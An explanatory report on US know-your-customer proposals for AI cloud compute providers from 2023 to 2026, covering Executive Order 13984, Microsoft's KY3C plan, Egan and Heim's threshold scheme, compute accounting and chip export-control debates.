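# Know-your-customer proposals for AI compute providers, 2023 to 2026

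## Know-your-customer rules and cloud computing before 2023

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and verify the information they give, before or while serving them. Banks are the most familiar example. From 2023, AI governance researchers and Microsoft proposed extending these rules to compute providers, the firms (mostly large cloud companies) that rent out the computing power developers use to train AI models. In an early and detailed proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should require providers to identify the customers that buy the most computing power.

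American banks had been subject to know-your-customer (KYC) rules for decades before 2023. In January 2021, the White House ordered identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The order was a response to hackers and does not mention AI, but the US rulemaking on AI compute that began in 2023 grew directly out of it.

### How developers rent computing power

Training an AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which developers run on many specialised chips at once. Egan and Heim write that training compute has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and give an estimate of $50 million for the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Most developers cannot practically build and maintain data centres for work on this scale, so they rent computing capacity. The provider owns and maintains the chips, while the customer connects over a network,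 installs its own software and, for most purposes, uses the machines as if it owned them. US rules call this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), as distinct from renting a finished application such as email.

The purchase itself tells the provider a fair amount. A customer generally specifies what type of chip it wants, how many, and how the provider should network them. It may commit to a total in the contract or keep buying as it goes. The provider bills by the hour, and from the hours it can work out how much computation the customer could have done:

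total operations ≤ number of chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

A thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds. No real training run keeps every chip at full speed, so a customer's bill gives only an upper limit on the computation performed. That limit is probably enough to tell an ordinary business customer from someone training a frontier model (a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous capabilities), because their computing use differs by orders of magnitude.

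A provider cannot easily tell what the operations were for. It does not see the customer's code and data, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the data. A provider can ask about the purpose but has trouble checking the answer, since training a new model and running a finished one for its users both take a great deal of computing power. As a starting point for research with the industry, Egan and Heim suggest using things the provider already knows, such as the type of cluster, the networking and the pattern of chip-hours, which tend to differ between the two uses. It is fair to read these details only as clues about the workload.

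Providers also did not necessarily know who was paying. When the US Commerce Department asked about current practice in 2021, companies and other commenters replied that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. These replies are summarized in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces export controls. A customer can also be a reseller, so the end user may be several contracts away from the company that owns the chips. As late as 2023, according to Egan and Heim, no US law required cloud providers to actively verify a customer's identity before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

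### What US banks must do

Banks face much heavier requirements under the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act. Egan and Heim summarise these as a set of linked duties. A bank must have a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping identity information. It must assess the risk that its customers pose and carry out "enhanced due diligence", or closer checks, on those it rates as higher risk. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. After the account is open, the bank must monitor its transactions and report suspicious activity to the government.

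Those reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that acts as regulator, investigator and financial intelligence unit. FinCEN has struggled with shell companies, which exist largely on paper and can hide the person behind a transaction. In response, it issued a rule requiring companies themselves to report their beneficial owners, defined as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. When Egan and Heim wrote, the rule was due to take effect in January 2024.

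According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce banks' legal reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry, and customers became more inventive about avoiding it.

The best-known way to avoid bank reporting rules is structuring, which means splitting a large sum into deposits too small to be reported. As of 2023, US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in any one day. Someone with $27,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, or by spreading the money over accounts at different banks. Each deposit would look ordinary. Congress responded by making structuring a crime in itself, even if the money comes from a legal source.

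Egan and Heim expected developers to use the same tactic in the cloud, splitting a large project into pieces that each fall below the government's threshold. The tactic may conceal more there than it does in banking. A bank identifies its customers when they open an account and uses the $10,000 threshold only to decide which transactions to report, so it still knows who is splitting up deposits. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the threshold determines whether the provider carries out the full identity check at all, so a customer who stays below it may avoid both the check and the report. Egan and Heim do ask providers to watch for a single entity posing as several customers and to share information with one another, although US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors.

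Bank KYC is expensive to run and depends on international institutions that took a long time to build. The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write common standards against money laundering, and its 40 recommendations include KYC requirements that member countries put into their own law. The Task Force also lists jurisdictions that fail to apply adequate safeguards and calls on its members to take extra care with customers from those places. A separate body, the Egmont Group, connects 166 national financial intelligence units so they can share information.

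### The 2021 order on foreign cloud customers

The US government first pursued know-your-customer rules for cloud providers because foreign hackers were renting American servers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an attacker opens an account under a false identity, pays with a stolen card, creates virtual servers for the attack and deletes them soon afterwards. Investigators who trace the attack to the provider then need legal process to get the account records, and by the time they succeed, the attacker has moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. If the attacker rented through a foreign reseller, the provider may have no useful records.

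The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) was the response. President Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, under a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations that would make US IaaS providers verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to keep, at a minimum:

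- the customer's name, national identification number and address;
- the means and source of payment, such as card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses;
- an email address and telephone contact details;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

The order has no size threshold. Its definition of an IaaS product covers free trials and "virtual private servers", which are slices of one physical machine, as well as whole machines for a single customer. A rule against hackers has to cover the smallest accounts, because a hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so a rule aimed at frontier developers can exempt almost all other customers. Much of the later difficulty in fitting AI into this framework comes from this difference.

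The order also requires less than the bank rules. Like them, it requires identification and record-keeping, but it does not mention beneficial owners or create a duty to report suspicious activity. Instead, it calls for recommendations from other officials on voluntary information-sharing. The Secretary may exempt providers, types of account or types of customer, for instance where a provider already follows good security practice against abuse.

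The order also provides for "special measures". If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a foreign person has a pattern of using US cloud services for cyberattacks, or that a foreign jurisdiction has a significant number of such people, the Secretary may prohibit accounts for them or attach conditions. The Secretary cannot make providers apply these measures until 180 days after the identity rules become final.

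### What Commerce had done by early 2023

Commerce had not finished when the 180 days ran out in July 2021. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) appeared two months later, on 24 September, as an advance notice, the stage at which an agency gathers views before it drafts a rule. It contained questions but no rule text. A central question was whether providers could verify foreign customers while sparing Americans, or would in practice have to check everybody, since a provider can hardly know that a customer is foreign without first finding out who the customer is. Commerce also asked whether providers knew the true users behind their resellers, and whether it should add a mechanism for reporting abnormal account activity, which would have brought the scheme closer to the bank model.

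Commerce received 21 comments, and then little happened in public for more than a year. In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the president, to study how foreign attackers abuse US infrastructure. According to NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023), the request concerned voluntary steps companies were already taking and covered telecommunications and internet service providers as well as cloud providers.

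The order returned to prominence in March 2023, under President Biden. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) committed the administration to implementing it. The strategy also said that foreign resellers with "multiple degrees of separation" from the US provider made it harder for the provider to act on complaints of abuse or answer legal demands. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, reported at the same time that Commerce had resumed work on the rules. It also quoted Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage Security, who welcomed the move but thought the level of detail providers would have to gather could raise privacy concerns.

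In early 2023 the United States had a two-year-old instruction to check foreign cloud customers but no regulation to carry it out. In July the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) gave Commerce until the end of September to publish a proposed rule, and Commerce published it about four months late. The delay may be partly because the Commerce office responsible for this and several related orders was new. A briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), describes the office as "nascent", with its first executive director only just in place in early 2024. The briefing also points to the difficulty of writing rules that meet urgent security concerns without stifling new technology.

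### Milestones, 2021 to 2026

The dates below include export controls on AI chips, which later became linked to cloud KYC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is the source for the 2022 chip controls, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* is the source for the events of 2025. The January 2026 entry draws on the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and the fuller text of that rule in the Federal Register. The sources for November 2026 are the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

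| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | President Trump signs Executive Order 13984 on identity checks for foreign IaaS customers. | White House |
| 24 September 2021 | Commerce publishes an advance notice with questions about how to implement the order. | Department of Commerce |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases export controls on advanced computing chips. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
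| March 2023 | The National Cybersecurity Strategy promises to implement Executive Order 13984. | White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tells Commerce to require reports when foreign customers train certain large AI models on US IaaS. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 29 January 2024 | BIS publishes a proposed rule under both executive orders. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
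| 13 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. | Mondaq |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and issues warning-sign guidance on IaaS providers that train models for companies based in China. | Mondaq |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves certain chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review, with a KYC condition against unauthorised remote access. | Bureau of Industry and Security; Federal Register |
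| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, in force from 19 November. | National Law Review; Legal 500 |

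## The case for identifying customers who train frontier models

When the Commerce Department resumed work on cloud identity checks in early 2023, it was still trying to catch hackers. Over the rest of that year, Microsoft and two AI governance researchers gave a different reason for such checks. They argued that a government cannot oversee the development of dangerous AI models if it does not know who is developing them. A frontier training run uses so many chips for so long that the company renting them out will almost certainly notice, even if the developer keeps its plans private. A government could therefore start with compute providers and their billing records to find out who is training the largest models.

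### What Microsoft asked of cloud operators

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, released on 25 May 2023, is a broad plan for AI law in which customer checks play a fairly small part. It proposes different duties for application developers, model developers and data centre operators. A new government agency would license the most capable models, an idea that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had put to Congress the week before. To get a licence, a developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and have internal and outside experts test it before release.

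Microsoft wanted to license the data centres as well, because a licensing regime like this is weak if a developer can train a model without telling anyone. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and perhaps for compliance with export controls. Developers of powerful models would have to train them in licensed data centres, although they could build their own if these met the same standards.

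Microsoft adapted the customer checks used in banking into a proposal it called "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, one's customers and one's content. "Know your cloud" would require developers to use a licensed data centre, and "know your content" would require labelling AI-generated content. "Know your customer" would fall on whichever company deals with the customer directly, which could be the model developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. Microsoft aimed this check mainly at people who use a finished model for something sensitive. For developers who rent chips to train a new model, it separately suggested that cloud operators could report substantial uses of compute that look like large training runs, which the regulator would then investigate.

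The blueprint does not say how large such a run would have to be or what the operator should find out about the customer. Microsoft called training compute an imperfect measure of what a model can do, since better algorithms keep reducing the amount a developer needs. It still proposed starting with a compute threshold and replacing it "in short order" with one based on capabilities. A capability threshold could work for licensing developers, but it is hard to see how a cloud operator would apply one. The operator can count the chip-hours a customer uses but cannot see what the customer's model can do, and nobody else can either before the model is trained. Customer checks would probably have to keep a compute threshold even if licensing switched to one based on capabilities.

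Microsoft had built the Iowa supercomputer, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, and it would itself have needed a licence under the rules it was proposing. That makes its support more credible, though a company of its size could also bear the cost of a licence more easily than a small rival. Egan and Heim saw Microsoft's position as goodwill that the government could use, but advised bringing in outside experts to keep the industry from steering its own regulator.

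Microsoft also tried to apply the idea without waiting for a law. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Outlines AI Commitments to Customers* (2023) reports that the company announced promises to its business customers on 8 June, including an "AI Assurance Program". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check*, Microsoft wanted to apply KY3C together with customers under that programme. However, a voluntary arrangement between a company and its clients does not give a government the names of developers.

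### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

Egan and Heim's October 2023 paper starts from the observation that more training compute typically produces a more capable model. If that holds, whoever runs the largest training runs is the most likely to produce the first model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or help a non-expert design a biological weapon. Nobody can predict well when such abilities will appear. In July 2023, seven leading US companies had promised the White House that they would follow voluntary safety and security standards, but the government could not enforce those promises, and they did not bind anyone else. Egan and Heim thought oversight of compute would help officials find developers they should be talking to (a point Whittlestone, Heim and colleagues had already made to the UK government) and check whether the seven were keeping their promises. They also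 wanted the scheme to support US limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Only customers above a compute threshold would face the full check. Egan and Heim suggested starting near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. Government and industry would then review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if algorithms became more efficient, since developers could then reach the same capabilities with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. A fixed threshold would cover more developers over time, because Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, a developer using a tenth of the threshold amount would reach it in about 20 to 40 months.

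The provider can check customers before they start if their contract commits them to a total amount of compute. For those who buy as they go, it would keep a running count and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Customers who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because chips were scarce in 2023 and anyone who wanted thousands in one connected cluster had to ask in advance and negotiate with a sales team. They also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or above it from the beginning.

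The provider would ask for the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, along with its governing documents and a list of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would also ask for any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. The provider would then check the answers against government registries in the United States and abroad. Egan and Heim thought customers would have most of this information ready, because their banks ask for it too. They added in a footnote that the provider should confirm that the customer is a legal entity, not an AI agent acquiring computing power for itself.

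The customer would tell the provider in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. If it planned to sublet any of that power, the provider would look into who was getting it. The provider would then watch for signs that the customer's account was wrong, such as usage that looked like training when the customer had said it would run a finished model, or repeated purchases of more computing power than the described project could need.

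**Reports on high-risk customers.** The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report any customer who matched one. Egan and Heim list factors that such a profile could include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods;
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, or large flows of data to and from one;
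- funding from an unclear source;
- a home country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list, which in August 2023 meant North Korea, Iran or Myanmar;
- a request for significantly more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced current models.

A bank's compliance staff would recognise most of these. Only the last concerns the model the customer might build, and it applies to requests well beyond the current frontier. That seems to leave a gap in the safety case. An American start-up with American owners and well-documented funding could train a model the size of GPT-4, pass the identity check and match nothing on the list. The provider would know who the customer was and keep the records, but would have no duty to tell the government. Microsoft's suggestion of reporting anything that looks like a large training run would have covered the start-up. The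 government could get the same result under Egan and Heim's scheme by writing a broader profile, but that would mean classing ordinary frontier developers as high-risk.

The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer who broke the scheme's rules. It could also use customer checks to enforce other rules. If the voluntary White House promises became law, for example, a provider could ask for confirmation that a developer followed safe development practices before giving it access. Egan and Heim wanted providers to face fines large enough to prevent the years of non-compliance seen in banking, and they suggested paying employees who report violations.

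Egan and Heim proposed that a new unit in the Commerce Department run the scheme, drawing on BIS, the financial crime specialists at FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They acknowledged that the providers would at first know far more than their regulator, but hoped that running the scheme would teach the government enough about AI to improve its other policies. They proposed two levels of scrutiny, with a light check for cloud customers in general and the thorough one above the threshold. They cited the 2021 order on foreign hackers as legal authority, but thought the president would probably need to issue another order to cover companies that train models on their own chips.

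The United States could begin alone because its companies dominated cloud computing, but Egan and Heim expected strict rules in one country to push some customers elsewhere over time. They recommended starting with diplomacy, particularly with Europe and Japan, and later creating an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force.

### From chip-hours to a threshold

To turn the upper limit from a customer's bill into an estimate for one training run, the provider multiplies it by two fractions:

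training FLOP ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × share of the hours spent on that run

Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to outside estimates for GPT-4 (OpenAI has not published the figure), and the customer rents H100s, the leading Nvidia AI chip of 2023. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the run achieves 40 percent of that peak speed in practice (its utilisation), each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the run takes 5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 14 million chip-hours. A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish in 23 days. At $5 per chip-hour, a price that Heim and Egan used later in 2023, the run would cost about $70 million.

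| Quantity | Value in the example | Does the provider know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 13.9 million | Yes, from the bill |
| Peak speed of each chip | 10^15 FLOP per second | Mostly: it knows the chip, but the speed depends on the number format the customer uses |
| Utilisation | 40 percent | No, unless it measures how busy the chips are |
| Share of the hours spent on one run | 100 percent | No |

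If the provider uses only the bill and the chip's rated speed, it gets 5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what the customer performed. Egan and Heim do not say which utilisation rate a provider should assume. If the provider assumes full speed, the 25,000-chip customer triggers the 80 percent warning after about seven days and crosses the threshold after about nine. If it assumes 40 percent, the warning comes after about 18 days and the customer crosses the threshold on the last day of the run. A provider could hardly trace a foreign company's beneficial owners in the few days between the warning and the threshold, so for a customer of this size the scheme depends on the provider doing the check when it negotiates the contract.

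The share of hours that goes to the final training run is even harder to know, because developers also run experiments and start again when something fails. Egan and Heim note that total use could be two to four times the compute in the final run. The same 14 million hours could then produce a model trained on only 0.5 to 1 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the threshold. For a safety scheme, this is the less serious mistake, because it leads to an unnecessary check on a company that was already near the frontier.

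The provider can also undercount a customer's operations. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at about twice that speed with 8-bit numbers, so a customer who can train at the lower precision gets up to twice as many operations for the same bill. A rule would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

### What the scheme leaves out

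Egan and Heim acknowledge that the scheme would miss some dangerous models. Even in 2023, specialised models that needed little compute had raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and others could make cyberattacks more targeted. A threshold low enough to catch them would swamp the government with information and burden many harmless customers, so Egan and Heim leave these models to other safeguards. The scheme also covers only the training run, not what happens to the model afterwards. Microsoft had warned in May that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could trivially move them from one country to another. Someone who obtains a copy does not need to rent a training cluster.

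Egan and Heim also concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, since the provider has only clues such as the type of cluster to go on. They leave inference, the running of a finished model for its users, to later policy. But providers count chip-hours the same way for inference and training, so a company that serves a popular chatbot may pass the threshold without training anything. The provider must either check such customers too or work out from the same clues which hours went into training.

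It is also unclear how much the government would learn. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen actors conducting training runs on the largest scale later that year, and a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips already gets a good deal of scrutiny from its supplier. They considered the objection that a legal duty would merely duplicate this scrutiny, and replied that some companies do only what the law strictly requires and that providers' private checks do not give the government consistent reports. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies mostly on reporting, which was the least developed part of the October design. The identity check itself would matter most for the rare customer whom nobody expected or who was posing as someone else.

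### What the authors changed by March 2024

Within two months, Heim and Egan returned to the subject in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a reply to a BIS request for comments on how export controls should treat cloud access. By then, President Biden's October order had set an initial threshold for reports on foreign customers' training runs at 10^26 operations, about five times the figure in the example above. They supported this threshold because it was above all existing models but would cover the next generation. They calculated that such a run would need 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 percent utilisation and would cost at least $350 million.

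The threshold of 10^26 operations was a real change from the October paper. A threshold at GPT-4's level would have applied to a few companies immediately. The higher one applied to nobody until someone trained a larger model, so a new company could have trained a model at GPT-4's level without an identity check.

Heim and Egan also wanted closer monitoring below the threshold. Every six months, Commerce would collect figures from providers on how much computing power customers in each region were contracting for. A sudden rise in one region could mean that developers were splitting large projects into smaller ones. Providers would also share information about customers nearing the threshold, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

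In the December comment, Heim and Egan also changed their treatment of inference, saying that the scheme should monitor large-scale deployment as well as development, although the only threshold they gave was still for training. They were more confident than before that a provider could tell training from inference. In training, a very large number of tightly connected chips exchange data in regular bursts and send little to the outside world. Inference can run on smaller groups of chips in several data centres, with constant traffic to many internet addresses and a dip at night when fewer people use the model. Heim and Egan set out to show that providers could recognise large training runs with high accuracy, but they called this early research, and they based the signs they list on knowledge of how the systems work, without testing them on real customers.

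In March 2024, Heim and Egan joined a larger group to write *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the wider role of compute providers. It took up the question of companies that train on their own chips, which the October paper had left for further research, and argued that a large technology company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its computing as internal or by not calling itself a customer. Otherwise, the scheme would miss some of the most important developers, several of which run their own data centres. The paper also urged the government to cover American customers at frontier scale, whom the October scheme had included but Biden's order had left out of its cloud checks.

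Heim and colleagues called the chip-hour calculation "compute accounting" and argued that the upper limit it gives is useful even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was running. They were less confident that providers could establish who the customer was. The October paper had assumed that company details would be easy to get. The 2024 paper points out that customers can fake much of what providers already collect, including names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but can hardly alter the record of which chips they used and for how many hours. For a well-funded customer who is actively hiding, Heim and colleagues thought that a provider might need the kind of enhanced due diligence that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the company and its owners.

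## The case for stopping restricted companies from renting AI chips

Egan and Heim wanted identity checks both to make frontier models safer and to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, which did not have to find out who the customer was. Several groups of researchers and a few members of Congress discussed this gap in 2023. Some wanted to exclude every customer in China, others preferred to refuse only certain organisations and monitor the rest, and some doubted that the problem was yet big enough to justify a new control.

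### Why renting a restricted chip was legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the chip controls on 7 October 2022. It said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. From 21 October, sellers needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance levels. The controls also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment, which included almost every chip worth using for large-scale AI.

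These controls applied to shipments, and BIS had decided 13 years earlier that renting out computing capacity was not a shipment. In reply to a question about cloud computing, BIS (2009) said that the export rules did not cover the service because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider was also not the exporter of whatever the customer computed, because the customer received the main benefit. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the rules define an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS concluded that a provider did not need to ask about its customers' nationality.

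This answer was reasonable given the facts BIS had in 2009. The request described a shifting pool of machines, and the provider could not see what program a customer was running or even which machine the customer was using. When a customer rents thousands of AI chips in one cluster for two months, by contrast, the provider knows exactly which chips it has set aside. But BIS reaffirmed its view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and did not change it when it wrote the chip controls.

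Under an exception in the 2009 opinion, an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. A provider counted as knowing if it was aware that this was highly probable, but a provider that never asks who its customers are will seldom be aware of that.

A well-known early example was iFlyTek, a state-backed Chinese AI company that the US government had blacklisted over human rights abuses. It was renting restricted Nvidia chips through the cloud, as Schneider, Fist and Heim pointed out in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (2023), which first appeared in Foreign Policy as *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023). They saw little practical difference between renting a chip and having it shipped, yet renting was legal even for a blacklisted company. It is less clear how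 much of this American cloud companies could have prevented, because data centres inside China still had smuggled chips and chips bought before the controls, which Chinese cloud companies could rent out without any American involvement.

### Which customers a restriction would cover

In May and June 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a two-part study of what BIS could do under its existing powers. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* began with a country-wide control that would bar anyone located in China from using the restricted chips through the cloud. The second part considered a control aimed at China's military, security and intelligence services and the companies that support them. American providers would have to refuse these customers all cloud computing, even on unrestricted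 chips.

BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, so CSET found only one power that could support either control. BIS can forbid "US persons" to support certain activities even when no goods are transferred. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and any person or company in the United States. Congress had widened this power in December 2022 to include support for foreign military, security and intelligence services, but BIS had not yet used the addition. CSET said only that BIS "arguably" had the authority to impose the country-wide control.

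A control on US persons depends on who makes the sale, regardless of where the chips are. In CSET's example, the French company OVHcloud rents computing power in an Indonesian data centre to a customer in China. The United States can intervene only if an American helps make the sale, so OVHcloud could avoid the control by taking Americans off its China sales team. An American cloud company could not avoid it this way, although its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries were not US persons. No other country had a comparable power, so allies could not easily join in, and American companies would bear most of the burden.

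The US persons power also applies only to people who know what they are supporting. Providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips those customers used, so BIS could act only if it later discovered that a provider had known it was serving a forbidden customer. CSET thought either control would probably be ineffective until the government introduced KYC requirements.

Even with KYC, refusing only customers with military or security ties would be harder than applying a country-wide ban. A ban mainly requires the provider to know where the customer is, while the narrower control requires it to find out what a company does and for whom. CSET thought it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese company was purely commercial, because under the policy of "military-civil fusion" the Chinese government uses civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. CSET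 still advised against the country-wide control and thought a targeted one might be more feasible.

### Representative Jackson's bill for a ban

On 17 July 2023 Representative Jeff Jackson, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced a bill to ban the remote use of restricted AI chips throughout China, with co-sponsors from both parties. One co-sponsor said in Office of Rep. Rich McCormick's *Congressman McCormick Bans China Exploiting American AI* (2023) that the bill was meant to ensure China could not remotely use chips it was unable to buy. According to the text in AGORA's *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to prohibit American persons and subsidiaries from supporting any remote use of the chips by an entity located in the People's Republic of China or Macau.

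Including subsidiaries would have closed one of the loopholes CSET had found. The words "located in" left another, since a Chinese company could apparently have rented the chips through an office in Singapore. The bill also lacked a KYC requirement. It took its definition of "support" from the existing rule on US persons, which depends on what the person knows, so a provider that asked its customers no questions might have served them legally. When writing the regulations, the Secretary could perhaps have required providers to ask. According to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2023), the bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, and it never became law.

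### Why Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban

Egan and Heim discussed Jackson's bill in their October 2023 paper. They agreed that Chinese access to AI chips through the cloud conflicted with the chip controls, but argued that renting chips does not need as strict a rule as selling them.

An export control has to refuse even small orders of advanced chips. A few chips in a Chinese laboratory would add little to what the country already has, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster, and the US government cannot take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country. When a customer rents chips, the provider keeps the hardware, counts the hours and can cut off access at any time. The government can therefore allow modest use and stop a customer who attempts a project on the scale of a frontier model.

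Chips are much harder to track after a sale than when they are rented out, because a cloud provider knows where its own chips are without any inspections. To address smuggling, Schneider and colleagues proposed that BIS register every restricted chip and inspect 5,000 a year at random to see whether the registered owners still had them. They estimated that this would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer. The sampling can work because such smuggling leaves many chips missing. If one in every 2,000 is gone, 5,000 random checks have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

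Schneider and colleagues called a blanket ban on Chinese use of advanced American cloud computing "a mistake", because customers could rent the same chips from a non-American provider that Washington did not control. Egan and Heim expected China to respond by concentrating on its own chips or finding access elsewhere. They also thought developers who rented American computing power would come to rely on American software, such as Nvidia's, and have less reason to develop their own.

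The proposal combined a KYC scheme with a narrow ban on American providers supplying computing power above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List. The table compares it with the other proposals of 2023.

| Proposal | Customers the provider must refuse | Use covered | What the provider needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's country-wide option | Anyone located in China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Any use of restricted chips | The customer's location and chips |
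| AGORA's text of the Jackson bill | Any entity located in the People's Republic of China or Macau | Any use of restricted chips | The customer's location and chips |
| CSET's targeted option | Chinese military, security and intelligence services and their supporters | Any cloud computing | What the customer does and for whom |
| Schneider and colleagues | Blacklisted organisations | Large quantities of restricted chips, with the strictest checks for the largest users | The customer's identity and scale of use |
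| Egan and Heim | Organisations on the Entity List | Use above a compute threshold | The customer's identity, owners and total use |

In their December 2023 comment to BIS, Heim and Egan also argued that the government could wait to cut off large-scale computing for a whole country. American companies led in frontier AI, so they would probably be the first to build each new generation of models and discover what it could do. President Biden's executive order of that October required them to give the government their safety test results, so officials would learn of a serious danger early and could quickly impose a cutoff. Heim and Egan did not think the models of 2023 were dangerous enough to justify one. In the meantime, KYC would alert the government if a customer from a country of concern contracted for a record amount of computing power.

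They also wanted the government to track smaller rentals, partly because a Chinese developer could get around a limit on single training runs. It could send many minor jobs to American clouds and keep its own best chips free for a large training run at home. No single rental would look alarming, but total Chinese use of American clouds would rise.

A provider can stop a training run but cannot take back a finished model, a weakness in the argument from metering that Heim and Egan do not really address. Once the customer has downloaded the weights, the United States has the same problem as with an exported chip, or a worse one, since weights are much easier to copy. The ability to cut off access is therefore valuable mainly during the run, which lasts 60 days in Heim and Egan's example. The timing argument similarly requires officials to recognise a danger and act before a Chinese developer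 catches up. That might work with a lead of a year or more, but it would be difficult with a lead of a few months.

### Doubts about the size of the problem

BIS had acknowledged the gap in October 2023. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the bureau said it was concerned that China could use rented computing to undermine the controls, and that it was still considering how to respond. Heim and Egan responded to its request for views, as did CSET (2024), which now recommended against any control on American companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

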